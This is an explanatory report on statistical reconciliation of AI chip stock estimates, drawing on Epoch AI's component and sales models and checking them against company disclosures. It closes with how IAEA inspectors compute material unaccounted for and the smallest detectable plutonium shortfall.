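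A failure may mean that the analyst understated all the errors, rather than that one figure is badly wrong. *A Lecture on the evaluation of atomic masses* describes a large adjustment of physics data where $\chi^2$ should have been about 534, give or take 33, but was 814. The lecture concludes that the input errors were on average 23 per cent too small, since the square root of 814/534 is 1.23. A chip analyst in that position could widen every interval by the same proportion.

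### Finding the wrong figure

Tamhane and Mah give the example of a process unit with two inflows and two outflows. Each stream contains three chemicals in known proportions, which gives three balances. The $\chi^2$ for the four flow readings is 8.46, above the limit of 7.81, so at least one reading is probably wrong. They then recalculate $\chi^2$ with one reading left out at a time, which lowers the limit to 5.99. It drops to 0.96 without the larger inflow and to 1.57 without the smaller outflow, but stays above 7 when either of the other two is left out. The larger inflow and smaller outflow readings are therefore the most likely to be wrong, but the test doesn't establish whether one or both are.

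If the engineers had used only the balance of total mass, the same readings would have passed easily, because the total imbalance is 0.63 standard deviations. All four readings would also have looked equally suspicious. A national chip balance has the same weakness because it is a single equation. In the imaginary country, each of the six figures would get the same score of 1.24, so the analyst couldn't tell whether the imports or the survey were at fault. Separate balances for each chip model, or for memory and packaging, would help locate the error.

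Unmeasured flows weaken the test further. Narasimhan and Bhatt simulated a small plant with six flows. When all six had meters, reconciliation reduced the error in the least accurately measured flow by about 61 per cent. When only three had meters, one of the three readings played no part in any remaining balance, so its error did not shrink. Smuggling is also unmeasured. If an analyst calculates it as whatever makes the balance hold, the balance will hold even if the other estimates are wrong. Estimating smuggling from court cases or market reports instead makes a test possible again.

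Reconciliation also assumes that no measurement has a systematic error, one that pushes it the same way every time. *Flow Fusion* (Sjulstad, Monteiro and Grimstad, 2024) describes this assumption as frequently invalid in most process industries. It covers a Norwegian oil field where each well had one physical meter and two computer models estimating its flow. In the spring of 2021, one model repeatedly estimated zero flow for a well that was open and producing. Including that estimate pulled the reconciled flow towards zero, and the test flagged the sound instruments too. The engineers needed extra rules to identify the faulty model. A chip analyst would likewise need outside knowledge to decide which estimate to drop.

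### Three estimates of one stock

Combining several estimates of the same quantity is the simplest kind of reconciliation, because the only constraint is that they must all end up equal. If the errors are independent, each estimate gets a weight proportional to one over its variance, and the combined error is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2}}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that an analyst has three estimates of a country's stock: 1.7 million H100e from vendor revenue (standard deviation 15 per cent), 2.0 million from memory supply (20 per cent) and 2.4 million from data-centre power (25 per cent). If the errors are independent, the revenue estimate gets 52 per cent of the weight, and the combined estimate is 1.92 million with a standard deviation of about 11 per cent.

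Now suppose that each error includes the same 10 per cent shared part, perhaps because all three estimates use the same chip ratings. Lista (2016), in *Combination of measurements and the BLUE method*, separates a common error $\sigma_c$ from the rest of each estimate's error. For two measurements his formula has two terms in the sum, and it extends to any number:

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\sigma_c^2 + \frac{1}{\sum_i 1/(\sigma_i^2-\sigma_c^2)}}$$

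Removing the shared 10 per cent error leaves private errors of 11.2, 17.3 and 22.9 per cent. Combining the estimates reduces the private error to 8.7 per cent but leaves the shared error unchanged, so the combined error is about 13 per cent. The next table adds more estimates, each with a 20 per cent error.

| Number of estimates | Error if independent | Error if each includes the same 10% |
|---|---|---|
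| 3 | 10.8% | 13.2% |
| 13 | 5.5% | 11.0% |
| 103 | 2.0% | 10.1% |

Adding more estimates that share the same chip ratings can never bring the combined error below 10 per cent. An estimate that doesn't depend on those ratings reduces the error much more. Adding one with a 20 per cent error to the original three would lower the combined error to about 11 per cent, as much as adding ten that share the ratings.

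The global test can't detect the shared error either. For the three estimates, $\chi^2$ is 1.6 if the errors are independent and 2.3 if they share the 10 per cent component, both below the limit of 5.99. If a wrong rating made all three estimates 20 per cent too high, they would still agree with each other just as well.

Lista also identifies two problems that matter for chip estimates. The first arises when errors are expressed as percentages. If the analyst calculates the errors of 15, 20 and 25 per cent from each estimate's own value, the low estimate looks more precise than it should, and the combined figure falls from 1.92 to 1.86 million. Applying the percentages to the combined value instead, and repeating the calculation if necessary, largely removes this bias.

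The other mistake is to assume full correlation in order to be cautious. For two estimates with errors of 15 and 25 per cent, the combined error is 12.9 per cent at zero correlation and rises to 15 per cent at a correlation of 0.6. Above that it falls, reaching 12.4 per cent at 0.9 and zero at 1, because the formula gives the less precise estimate a negative weight to cancel the shared error. That works only if the analyst knows the correlation very precisely, which is unlikely for chips.

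When the correlations between estimates are unknown, the number of estimates is a poor measure of how much evidence there is. *Robust test statistics for data sets with missing correlation information* (2021) makes this point about experimental data, where strongly correlated points arguably contain less information than the same number of independent points.

### The residuals in Epoch's component model

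Epoch AI's component model also uses separate evidence on supply and use, but it doesn't reconcile the two. For each quarter, it subtracts the packaging and memory used by the four designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) from total supply and records the remainder as "Other". Because the model adjusts neither supply nor use, every error in them ends up in "Other".

The most striking residual is for HBM in the last quarter of 2024, at 36 per cent of supply, or about $2.65 billion out of $7.5 billion. (Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* gives about 38 per cent.) In the next quarter it fell to 15 per cent, or about $940 million. Epoch AI links the high figure to reports that Chinese companies stockpiled memory before the American export controls of December 2024, and the later drop to lower Chinese use once the controls applied. SemiAnalysis estimates that Samsung sent 7 million stacks to China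 in December. At 16 gigabytes a stack and $12 to $15 a gigabyte, these would have cost $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion, between half and two-thirds of the fourth-quarter residual.

The match is inexact. In Epoch's model, the four designers used 64 to 68 per cent of HBM throughout 2024, which leaves about a third of supply unaccounted for in every quarter. This residual grew from roughly $1.7 billion in the third quarter to $2.65 billion in the fourth, mainly because the whole market grew by half. The increase of about $1 billion is less than the reported December shipments. Both figures could still be right if Chinese companies were already buying heavily in the third quarter. SemiAnalysis's estimates are consistent with this, because they include another 4.4 million stacks shipped by Samsung to China outside December.

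The global test measures how strongly the late-2024 balance supports the stockpiling account. An illustrative calculation assumes standard deviations of $0.75 billion for supply and $0.4 billion for the four designers' use. It also assumes that ordinary purchases by everyone else totaled $1.0 billion, with a standard deviation of $0.5 billion.

| Account of the quarter | Unexplained memory | $\chi^2$ | Limit |
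|---|---|---|---|
| With $1.5bn of December stockpiling (standard deviation $0.2bn) | $0.15bn | 0.02 | 3.84 |
| Without stockpiling | $1.65bn | 2.80 | 3.84 |

The account with stockpiling fits much better, but the test doesn't reject the one without it. The main evidence for the stockpile is therefore the reported shipments and their timing, and the residual is supporting evidence.

### Quarters when use nearly exceeds supply

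Some residuals are close to zero. Estimated use of CoWoS capacity reached 98 per cent in the last quarter of 2024 and 99 per cent in the first quarter of 2025. Estimated use of HBM capacity reached 97 per cent in the last quarter of 2025. Epoch AI treats the residuals in these quarters only as rough signals.

The HBM figure for late 2025 depends heavily on how Epoch dates Nvidia's inventory. Epoch assigns 70 per cent of Nvidia's stored memory and all of its unfinished chips to that quarter. But the inventory comes from a balance sheet dated nearly four weeks into January 2026, so some of the memory probably belongs to the next quarter. Moving 3 per cent of the quarter's estimated use into January would double the residual.

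Annual totals avoid most of these timing errors. For 2025, Epoch AI puts the probability that use exceeded supply at about zero for CoWoS and 5 per cent for HBM. The median HBM residual for the year is about 10 per cent of supply. If the error is normally distributed, a 5 per cent chance of a residual below zero implies a standard deviation of about 6 per cent of supply and a 90 per cent interval from zero to about 20 per cent of supply, or $7 billion.

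With the same 6 per cent error, the 3 per cent residual in the last quarter of 2025 would have about a 30 per cent chance of being below zero. The true chance is probably higher, since estimates for single quarters are less certain than those for the whole year.

### What could be in a residual

A positive residual has several possible explanations, and they apply differently to packaging and memory.

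| Explanation | Packaging residual | Memory residual | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers outside the four designers | Possible | Possible | Orders or shipments to other companies |
| Idle capacity | Possible | Unlikely | Reports of unused production lines |
| Inventory held by partners | Possible | Possible | Partners' accounts |
| Timing | Mainly in single quarters | Mainly in single quarters | An opposite error in the next quarter |
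| Error in the model | Possible | Possible | Later disclosures by companies |

Idle capacity can explain a packaging residual because the supply figure is the number of wafers TSMC could process. The HBM supply figure comes from sales, so someone bought the residual memory unless the estimate is wrong. The buyer could be Huawei, Cambricon, Meta, Microsoft or one of several smaller companies, all of which are outside the four designers Epoch counts.

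Some of the missing memory may be inventory for chips that the model covers. Epoch AI doesn't model inventory for Google or Amazon, since their manufacturing partners hold the parts, and acknowledges that it probably understates their memory use. At the model's estimated shares, the two companies used about $4.9 billion of HBM in 2025. If their partners built up an extra two months' supply during the year, that would be about $800 million, nearly a quarter of the annual residual.

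Timing errors can move a residual from one quarter to another. If a tenth of the memory use assigned to early 2025 really happened in late 2024, the late-2024 residual would fall from $2.65 billion to about $2.1 billion, and the early-2025 residual would rise from $0.94 billion to about $1.5 billion. Their sum would stay at $3.6 billion. This is a reason to add quarters together before interpreting the residual, although here doing so would also hide the effect of the export controls.

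Annual estimates of supply and use can also be mismatched if they cover different periods. The main version of Epoch AI's model covers calendar year 2025 and estimates $35.1 billion of HBM supply and $31.5 billion of use, which leaves $3.6 billion. An alternative version matches supply to the chips shipped in 2025. Because memory goes into a chip about eight weeks before it ships, this version counts supply from about November 2024 to November 2025 and gets $31.6 billion. An analyst who mistakenly compared this supply figure with the main version's use would find only $0.1 billion left over.

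Model error can be just as large. In March 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after taking account of Amazon's disclosures. In the current model, Amazon used 6 per cent of HBM in 2025. If Amazon's memory use is proportional to its chip count, the old estimate would raise that share to nearly 11 per cent and cut the total residual from 10 per cent to about 5 per cent.

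The supply side has similar problems. Suppose Epoch calculated the late-2024 HBM market from SK Hynix's revenue and a 55 per cent market share. If the true share was 60 per cent, the market was worth $6.9 billion instead of $7.5 billion, and the residual was about $2.0 billion. Under the same assumption, the residual can reflect Samsung's December shipments only if the market-share data captured them.

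### How independent the cross-checks are

To validate the model, Epoch AI compares its estimates with those of banks and research firms. The table shows the comparisons for CoWoS wafers.

| Designer and year | Epoch's estimate | Outside estimate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, 2024 | 187,000 | 192,000 (JP Morgan) | −3% |
| AMD, 2024 | 49,000 | 45,000 (JP Morgan) | +9% |
| Google, 2024 | 51,000 | 70,000 (JP Morgan) | −27% |
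| AMD, 2025 | 55,000 | 52,000 (JP Morgan) | +6% |
| Google, 2025 | 81,000 | 96,000 (JP Morgan) | −16% |
| Google, 2025 | 81,000 | 80,000 (Global Semi Research) | +1% |

SemiWiki, a semiconductor industry site, puts Google's share of CoWoS demand at 13 per cent, the same as Epoch, and AMD's at 8 per cent, compared with Epoch's 8.6 per cent.

These outside estimates are only partly independent, although Epoch AI describes them as independent. Epoch also uses SemiWiki's year-end capacity figures, supplemented by TrendForce's for 2025, to calculate total CoWoS supply. If SemiWiki's capacity figures are wrong, the error affects Epoch's shares and may also affect SemiWiki's, so agreement between the two sets of shares can't confirm the capacity figures.

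JP Morgan's estimates are probably more independent, although the bank doesn't publish its method and may use some of the same industry reports. They also differ most from Epoch's. If Epoch and JP Morgan each have independent errors of 10 per cent, the global test gives a $\chi^2$ of 5.4 for the three 2024 comparisons, below the limit of 7.81, so errors of this size could explain the differences. The Google comparison contributes over 90 per cent of the $\chi^2$. JP Morgan attributes the wafers for Google's chips to Broadcom, which also makes chips for Meta, so the two estimates may not cover the same products.

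Epoch's 2025 figures leave a residual of about 84,000 CoWoS wafers not attributed to the four designers. Using JP Morgan's figure for Google instead would reduce the residual by 18 per cent, to 69,000.

For memory, the comparison is with TrendForce's estimates of each designer's share of HBM by value in 2025.

| Buyer | Epoch | TrendForce |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 69% | 68% |
| AMD | 7% | 10% |
| Google | 8% | 9% |
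| Amazon | 6% | 8% |
| **Everyone else** | **10%** | **5%** |

Epoch's and TrendForce's estimates of each designer's share of memory differ by at most 3 percentage points, and Epoch calls the two sets broadly consistent. But TrendForce's shares are mostly higher, so it leaves only half as much memory for everyone else, or $1.75 billion instead of $3.5 billion in a $35 billion market. TrendForce's higher shares for Google and Amazon fit Epoch's admission that it probably undercounts their memory. Agreement about the large buyers is therefore poor evidence about the residual, which matters most in a search for missing chips.

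Comparing chip sales with memory supply may be a better check than any of these analyst estimates, because Epoch AI bases the first mostly on chip vendors' accounts and the second on memory makers'. If Epoch had undercounted the four designers' chips by more than about 11 per cent in 2025, the chips' actual memory use would exceed the central estimate of HBM supply. The check cannot detect an overcount, because the true residual would then be larger than the published one and the balance would still hold.

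## How published estimates fared when companies disclosed totals

Agreement between analysts is weak evidence when they use the same sources. A total from the company that made or bought the chips is a better test of an estimate, but companies have published only a few. The table compares these totals with the estimates. For Nvidia's unsold H20s, the comparison is with press reports.

| Chips | Estimate | Range | Disclosed or reported | Estimate ÷ disclosure |
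|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Hopper, to October 2025 | 4.3m | 3.6m–5.1m | 4m | 1.08 |
| Nvidia Blackwell, to October 2025 | 2.54m | 2.2m–3.0m | 3m | 0.85 |
| Amazon Trainium2, first estimate | 2.5m | None given | 1.4m | 1.79 |
| Amazon Trainium2, data-centre model | 1.9m | 1.3m–2.7m | 1.4m | 1.36 |
| Nvidia H20s written down in 2025 | 0.6m–0.7m | Same | 0.6m–0.7m | About 1 |

The ends of the Hopper and Blackwell ranges are the sum of the quarterly 5th percentiles and the sum of the quarterly 95th percentiles in Epoch AI's January 2026 table. These ranges are correct 90% intervals only if the errors are perfectly correlated across quarters.

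### Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell totals

In October 2025, Jensen Huang told a conference in Washington that Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs and 6 million Blackwell GPUs outside China. The Blackwell figure counts dies, at two per package, so it equals 3 million packages.

Epoch's Hopper estimate is 8 per cent above Huang's figure, and it could be exactly right, since anything from 3.5 million to 4.5 million rounds to 4 million. But Epoch already knew Huang's figure when it released its database, which according to The Decoder was on 8 January 2026, more than two months after the speech. Later that month it raised its Hopper price estimates because a bug fix had pushed the count above Nvidia's. The close match is therefore poor evidence that the model would have predicted the total.

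The revenue figures also fit less well than the chip counts. Epoch AI estimates that Hopper chips brought in about $126 billion, while Huang put the figure at $100 billion. At his implied price of $25,000 per chip, Epoch's revenue would mean 5 million chips, 25 per cent more than his 4 million. Only a price near $30,000 would bring the count close to that. Rounding and server parts that Nvidia sold with the chips could each explain part of the gap. Sales of the lower-grade L40, which Epoch leaves out of its model, were probably too small to explain much of it.

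The Blackwell estimate is 15 per cent too low, which rounding doesn't explain. Epoch's 2.54 million packages contain 5.1 million dies, which Huang would presumably have rounded to 5 million. Epoch suggests that it may have assigned too much revenue to Hopper or set its Blackwell prices too high, partly by ignoring cheaper versions of the chips.

A rough calculation suggests that the first explanation isn't enough. If the $7.8 billion that Epoch attributed to 300,000 surplus Hoppers, at $26,000 each, was really Blackwell revenue, it would account for about 200,000 more Blackwell packages at Epoch's average price of about $39,200. That would close less than half of the gap. Closing the rest would require an average Blackwell price about 9 per cent lower, near the bottom of Epoch's range.

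The two errors largely cancel in the total number of chips, where the model's estimate is 6.85 million and Huang's figure is 7 million. They cancel less in computing power, where the model's total is 7 per cent too low if each Blackwell counts as 2.5 H100e.

The Blackwell gap also gives some evidence on whether price errors carry over from one quarter to the next. If all the errors in Epoch's table were independent, the 90% interval for the Blackwell total would be 2.38 million to 2.70 million packages, and Huang's figure of 3 million would be nearly five standard deviations above the estimate. Even 2.75 million, the lowest number of packages that rounds to 6 million dies, would be 2.2 standard deviations above it. If the errors are fully correlated, 3 million is just outside the interval and 2.75 million is well inside. Large shared errors therefore fit the disclosure much better than independent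 ones.

Reports of the speech differ on the period that the 6 million covers. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Dismisses AI Bubble Concerns, Reportedly Projects $500B in GPU Sales* (2025) reports that Nvidia shipped them over the past four quarters, whereas CRN's *7 Big Nvidia Products, Partnerships And Takeaways From GTC DC 2025* (2025) gives the period as "so far this year". If CRN's wording is right, the estimate should exclude about 200,000 packages from late 2024, which would make it 22 per cent too low instead of 15. Huang's revenue forecast at the same event was also imprecise, and Nvidia's finance team later corrected it, according to *NVIDIA’s CEO “Misspoke” About $500 Billion Revenue From Blackwell + Rubin* (Zuhair, 2025).

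An earlier slide was even easier to misread. In March 2025, Manufacturing Dive (2025) reported that Nvidia had already sold 3.6 million Blackwells that year to the four largest American cloud companies. That figure was probably for orders, since Epoch's table lists only about 720,000 packages shipped to all customers by the end of that month. Even if the slide counted dies, with two in each package, 1.8 million packages at $37,000 each would have cost $67 billion, about six times Nvidia's Blackwell revenue for the quarter to January. An analyst who took the figure for shipments would have replaced a reasonable estimate with one at least 2.5 times as high.

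### Amazon's Trainium2

Epoch AI's first estimate for Trainium2, in January 2026, was 2.5 million chips by the end of 2025. Epoch gave no interval but noted in the data that it was "relatively confident" the total exceeded 2 million. A month later, Amazon announced that 1.4 million had "landed", 30 per cent below the 2 million figure. Epoch had identified Trainium as its least certain estimate.

Amazon's figure is slightly vague. The company said "over 1.4 million" on its earnings call, according to Constellation Research's *Amazon sees $200 billion in capex ahead, AWS sales surge 24%*. "Landed" could mean delivered or running, and the figure probably describes early February, not the end of December. Epoch AI suggests that these uncertainties add an error of about 10 per cent, far too little to explain the difference.

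The more likely cause is the chain of assumptions used to get from two data centres to the world total. Epoch's model puts about 1.03 million chips at Amazon's two sites for Anthropic, and the central values of its other inputs imply that these were 58 per cent of all Trainium2s. If the count at the sites was right, their share was 74 per cent of Amazon's total, compared with 41 per cent of the first estimate of 2.5 million. Epoch may also have overcounted the chips at the sites. If the 58 per cent share was right, Amazon's total implies that the sites held about 810,000.

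The disclosed total falls at about the 9th percentile of the model's range of 1.3 million to 2.7 million, if the range is log-normal. This is only weak evidence that the range is accurate, because the range appears in documentation that Epoch revised after Amazon's announcement.

A forecast based on packaging came much closer. In February 2025, Morgan Stanley used the allocation of TSMC's CoWoS wafers to forecast 1.1 million Trainium2s for that year. SemiAnalysis's production chart suggests that about 80 per cent of all Trainium2s made by the end of 2025 were made that year. Together, these figures imply a total of just under 1.4 million. The forecast could have been accurate by luck, but the calculation did not require assuming how many of Amazon's chips were in two particular places.

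In April 2026, Amazon also reported that more than 2.1 million AI chips had landed in the previous 12 months. Over half were Trainium, which means at least 1.05 million Trainiums. Epoch's revised volumes for the four quarters to March 2026 are consistent with this, adding up to 1.27 million. If deliveries had stayed at the 575,000 a quarter that Epoch first estimated for late 2025, the year's Trainium total would have been 2.15 million. That would not have fitted Amazon's figure, because it leaves almost no room for the Nvidia GPUs that Amazon also buys.

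Amazon's later figures are less useful for counting chips. Mint's *Amazon's cloud business grows 39%, but $42 billion in cash flows out* (2026) reports that in July Amazon put its chip business's revenue at more than $25 billion a year. In April that business included Graviton, a general-purpose processor, and Nitro, neither of which is an AI accelerator. Dividing the revenue by a price for Trainium would therefore overcount Trainium chips.

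### Unsold H20s and Cambricon's unit counts

When the United States restricted H20 exports in April 2025, Nvidia wrote down $1.9 billion of inventory. Epoch AI divided that amount by the chip's production cost and got 600,000 to 700,000 H20s, which matches the range in independent reports. The calculation implies a production cost of about $2,700 to $3,200 per chip.

The match is encouraging, but the press figures may come from the write-down. A later sale provides another check. Jon Peddie Research's *AI processor sales are moving all the needles* reports that Nvidia released $180 million of H20 inventory to a customer outside China. If that inventory was valued at production cost, it contained 57,000 to 66,000 chips. Nvidia's revenue from what appears to be the same sale was about $650 million, which corresponds to 57,000 chips at the 2025 price of about $11,400 each. The cost and price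 assumptions are at least consistent with each other.

Chips that a company has written down can still enter a national stock, and an analyst who treated them as scrapped would miss them. AMD wrote down $800 million of MI308X chips, which it made for China, then reversed $360 million of that when it received export licences and sold some of the chips.

Cambricon's unit counts allow a small check on estimates for a Chinese chip designer. The company's 2025 annual report implies that it produced about 25,042 chips in 2024. Epoch AI treats them all as Siyuan 590s, Cambricon's main AI chip. Independent estimates had put shipments of that model at 25,000 to 26,000, but the analysts don't publish their methods and may also have started from company figures.

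Cambricon's 2025 accounts show how an outdated price could distort an estimate based on revenue. Epoch calculates that the average price of a Siyuan 590 rose by 26 per cent, from about 46,600 yuan in 2024 to 58,800 yuan in 2025, possibly because Cambricon's main customer had received a large discount in 2024. An analyst who divided the 2025 revenue by the 2024 price would have estimated about 139,000 chips instead of 110,000.

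### Corrections outside the intervals

Some errors come from a model's code or bookkeeping, and a simulation that varies prices and shares doesn't allow for them. Epoch published these corrections in the first four months of 2026:

| Date | Correction | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 29 January | New production mix and margins for Google's TPUs | TPU computing power up 36% |
| 29 January | Bug in Nvidia prices, followed by higher price assumptions | Almost no change in the Hopper total |
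| 23 March | Amazon's disclosure replaced the estimate from data centres | Trainium2 count down from about 2.5m to 1.4m |
| 15 April | Oracle's chips removed from "Other" owners | Ownership total down by about 1m H100e |
| 30 April | Smuggled chips added to the ownership data | More chips assigned to China |

The April double count is the clearest bookkeeping error. Epoch estimates how many Nvidia chips each large company owns and assigns the remainder to "Other", but it had not properly subtracted Oracle's chips, so they were counted twice. Epoch AI (2026) puts the excess at about 1 million H100e, or 5 per cent of the world total. That is roughly as many as it estimated Chinese companies owned, excluding smuggled chips. Checking that the owners' chips add up to total sales can catch such errors, and the two databases agreed after the correction.

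The correction to the TPU estimate was larger than the model's usual uncertainty. The old figure for computing power was 26 per cent below the new one, while Epoch's current 90 per cent interval for Google's TPUs extends only about 20 per cent below the central estimate.

Corrections can also cancel out in a total. In Epoch AI's January table, the extra TPU computing power comes to about 820,000 H100e, while cutting 1.1 million Trainium2s removed about 740,000 H100e. The world total therefore barely changed between the two versions, although the estimates for both companies had been badly wrong.

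For a single country, a change in what the data cover can affect the total more than any of these errors. Adding Epoch AI's figure of 660,000 H100e for smuggled chips to the little over 1 million H100e it had assigned to Chinese owners would raise the Chinese total by about 60 per cent, without changing the world total. Epoch updated its sales database again on 24 November 2026, so anyone citing a total should give the version date.

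### How far the results apply

The errors were smallest where a company reported its revenue or inventory and analysts knew roughly what a chip sold for or cost to make. The first Trainium2 estimate relied on more assumptions and was wrong by almost a factor of two.

Three cases are far too few to show whether the 90% intervals are reliable. Two of the disclosed totals fell inside their ranges, and Blackwell's fell just outside. Assuming the cases are independent, the chance of exactly one miss in three is 24% if the intervals contain the true value 90% of the time, and 43% if they contain it only 60% of the time. The test is weaker still because Epoch had fitted its Hopper prices to the disclosure.

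The largest estimates from indirect evidence haven't been checked against company totals. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs (2 million H100e) in the third quarter of 2026, about as much computing power as China's stock at the end of 2025. That figure depends on assumptions about margins and product mix, and neither Google nor Broadcom publishes a count. Huawei hasn't disclosed its output either, and estimates for 2025 differ by a factor of four.

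None of these cases involves deliberate concealment. Nvidia and Amazon wanted investors to know how many chips they had sold or installed, and securities law penalises false accounts. A state with an undeclared stock would want to hide it. It could buy through intermediaries, keep chips out of known data centres and falsify records, which would make several data sources undercount its chips at once. Errors of 8 or 15 per cent for a company that publishes its revenue therefore can't be used to estimate how many chips such a state could hide.

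## How nuclear inspectors test for missing material

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons declare their plutonium and enriched uranium to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). For more than fifty years, IAEA inspectors have checked that none of this material has been diverted to weapons. A state that wanted to divert some would know roughly how large the measurement errors were and could try to keep the missing amount within them. Inspectors therefore need to know how much material could disappear before they would probably notice.

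### Material unaccounted for

A plant operator measures everything in the plant at the start and end of an accounting period, usually a year, and records what enters and leaves in between. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted For* gives the calculation that follows:

$$\text{MUF} = (P_B + X - Y) - P_E$$

where

- $P_B$ is the measured inventory at the beginning of the period;
- $X$ is everything that was added;
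- $Y$ is everything that was removed;
- $P_E$ is the measured inventory at the end.

The part in brackets is the book inventory, the amount that should be in the plant according to the records. Material unaccounted for (MUF) is the book inventory minus the amount the operator found. MUF is positive when material seems to be missing and negative when there seems to be too much.

Suppose a plant starts the year with 600 kg of plutonium and receives 8,000 kg in spent fuel. It ships 7,850 kg as product and sends 100 kg to waste. The book inventory is then 650 kg. If the operator measures 620 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 30 kg.

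Material unaccounted for (MUF) is rarely zero in a plant that handles plutonium as liquid or powder, even if nobody has taken any. Every measurement has an error. Some plutonium sticks to pipes, filters and the insides of glove boxes (sealed cabinets in which workers handle material through built-in gloves), where it is hard to measure. Some goes into waste that is too radioactive or too mixed to measure well. Plutonium also decays, so the operator has to subtract the expected loss from the books.

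The Citizens' Nuclear Information Center (CNIC), a Japanese group critical of nuclear power, published the accounts of the Tokai reprocessing plant in *Data: Japan's Separated Plutonium Inventory (as at 2004)*. A reprocessing plant dissolves spent reactor fuel and separates out the plutonium. In 2004, Tokai moved 5.9 kg of plutonium into stored waste and recovered 4.3 kg from it. It lost 1.6 kg to decay, and a further 1.0 kg was unaccounted for. CNIC reports that the next year the plant had 0.6 kg more plutonium than expected from its books.

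### The standard deviation of MUF

To judge whether a MUF is suspicious, an inspector needs its standard deviation, $\sigma_{\text{MUF}}$. Each measurement has a random error, which changes from one measurement to the next, and a systematic error, which stays the same, such as the error from a badly calibrated tank gauge. The two errors combine like the private and shared errors in a series of quarterly chip estimates.

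If an operator measures a total flow $M$ in $n$ equal batches, the variance of the total is

$$\sigma^2 = M^2\left(\frac{r^2}{n} + s^2\right)$$

where $r$ is the relative random error of one measurement and $s$ is the relative systematic error.

The next table applies the formula to the imaginary plant, assuming that it receives 200 batches of plutonium and ships 200. The 25 per cent error on waste is the figure that the IAEA's safeguards glossary gives for a separate waste store. The other error sizes are assumptions, chosen to give a total error close to 1 per cent of the plant's throughput.

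| Source of error | Amount | Relative error | Standard deviation | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receipts, systematic | 8,000 kg | 0.8% | 64 kg | 68% |
| Product, systematic | 7,850 kg | 0.4% | 31 kg | 16% |
| Waste | 100 kg | 25% | 25 kg | 10% |
| Opening and closing inventories | 600 kg and 620 kg | 2% each | 17 kg | 5% |
| Receipts and product, random | 200 batches each | 1% and 0.5% per batch | 6 kg | under 1% |
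| **MUF** | | | **78 kg** | **100%** |

The random errors add little to $\sigma_{\text{MUF}}$ because they average out over 200 batches. If the operator measured twice as many batches, $\sigma_{\text{MUF}}$ would fall by less than 0.2 kg, whereas halving the systematic error in receipts would reduce it to about 55 kg. The waste contains just over 1 per cent of the plutonium but accounts for 10 per cent of the variance.

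The calculation assumes that the errors in the table are independent. If the operator measured receipts and product with the same miscalibrated instrument, the errors would partly cancel, because receipts are added and product is subtracted.

### The smallest detectable shortfall

The imaginary plant's MUF of 30 kg is well within its standard deviation of 78 kg, so measurement error alone could explain it. An inspector deciding how large a MUF should cause alarm has to accept some risk of a false alarm, because the errors happen to be large, and some risk of missing a real loss, because the errors happen to hide it.

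If the errors are normally distributed, the calculation has three steps:

1. When nothing is missing, MUF averages zero. It exceeds $1.645\,\sigma_{\text{MUF}}$ by chance 5 per cent of the time. Setting the alarm at that level gives a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent.
2. When an amount $L$ is missing, MUF averages $L$. The probability of an alarm is the probability that MUF still exceeds $1.645\,\sigma_{\text{MUF}}$.
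3. For that probability to be 95 per cent, the average has to be another $1.645\,\sigma_{\text{MUF}}$ above the alarm level.

The smallest detectable shortfall at these rates is therefore

$$L = (1.645 + 1.645)\,\sigma_{\text{MUF}} = 3.29\,\sigma_{\text{MUF}}$$

This is also the width of a 90% interval.

| Amount missing | Probability of an alarm |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% |
| 1 standard deviation | 26% |
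| 1.645 standard deviations | 50% |
| 2 standard deviations | 64% |
| 3 standard deviations | 91% |
| 3.29 standard deviations | 95% |

A loss smaller than 3.29 standard deviations can still be detected, and one half that size has an even chance of causing an alarm. If an inspectorate wanted false alarms only 1 per cent of the time, perhaps because wrongly accusing a state would be harmful, the shortfall would have to be 3.97 standard deviations to give the same 95 per cent chance of detection.

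The test also assumes that the operator reports honestly. An operator who stole 50 kg could overstate the closing inventory by 50 kg and leave MUF unchanged. Inspectors therefore measure some of the same material themselves and test whether their results differ from the operator's by more than error would explain. By 1995 the IAEA had collected more than 50,000 pairs of these measurements, according to *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency*, a report that year by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. The scatter of the differences shows how large the random errors are, and their average indicates systematic error.

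### A large reprocessing plant

The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" of plutonium as 8 kg, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Unsafeguardable Enriching Uranium and Reprocessing Spent Fuel*. This is roughly the amount from which a state could make a bomb. The IAEA aims to detect a diversion of separated plutonium within a month.

Some experts consider 8 kg too high. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* reproduces estimates from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group. The plutonium needed for a 20-kiloton weapon ranges in these estimates from 3 kg for a designer with high technical capability to 6 kg for one with low capability.

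Japan's Rokkasho plant shows how far a large facility can be from detecting even 8 kg. The calculation needs the plant's yearly throughput and the relative error of its balance:

- **Throughput.** The Office of Technology Assessment lists a design capacity of 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. Greenpeace's *New Japanese plutonium plant to increase proliferation risk* (2002) estimated that the plant could produce as much as 8,000 kg of plutonium from it, or 1 per cent of the fuel's weight. This is probably near the top of the range. According to The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003), the smaller Tokai plant had extracted 6.9 tonnes of plutonium from 1,003 tonnes of fuel, or 0.69 per cent. At that rate, Rokkasho would produce 5.5 tonnes a year.
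- **Error.** The IAEA expects a standard deviation of 1 per cent when a plutonium reprocessing plant closes its balance. The agency set this value in the 1970s from operating experience, so a modern plant may do better.

With 8 tonnes of plutonium and a 1 per cent error, $\sigma_{\text{MUF}}$ is 80 kg. The smallest detectable shortfall is 3.29 times that, or about 260 kg. The table also gives the result for the lower throughput and for an assumed error of 0.5 per cent.

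| Plutonium per year | Error | $\sigma_{\text{MUF}}$ | Alarm level | Smallest detectable shortfall | In significant quantities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.0 tonnes | 1% | 80 kg | 132 kg | 263 kg | 33 |
| 5.5 tonnes | 1% | 55 kg | 90 kg | 181 kg | 23 |
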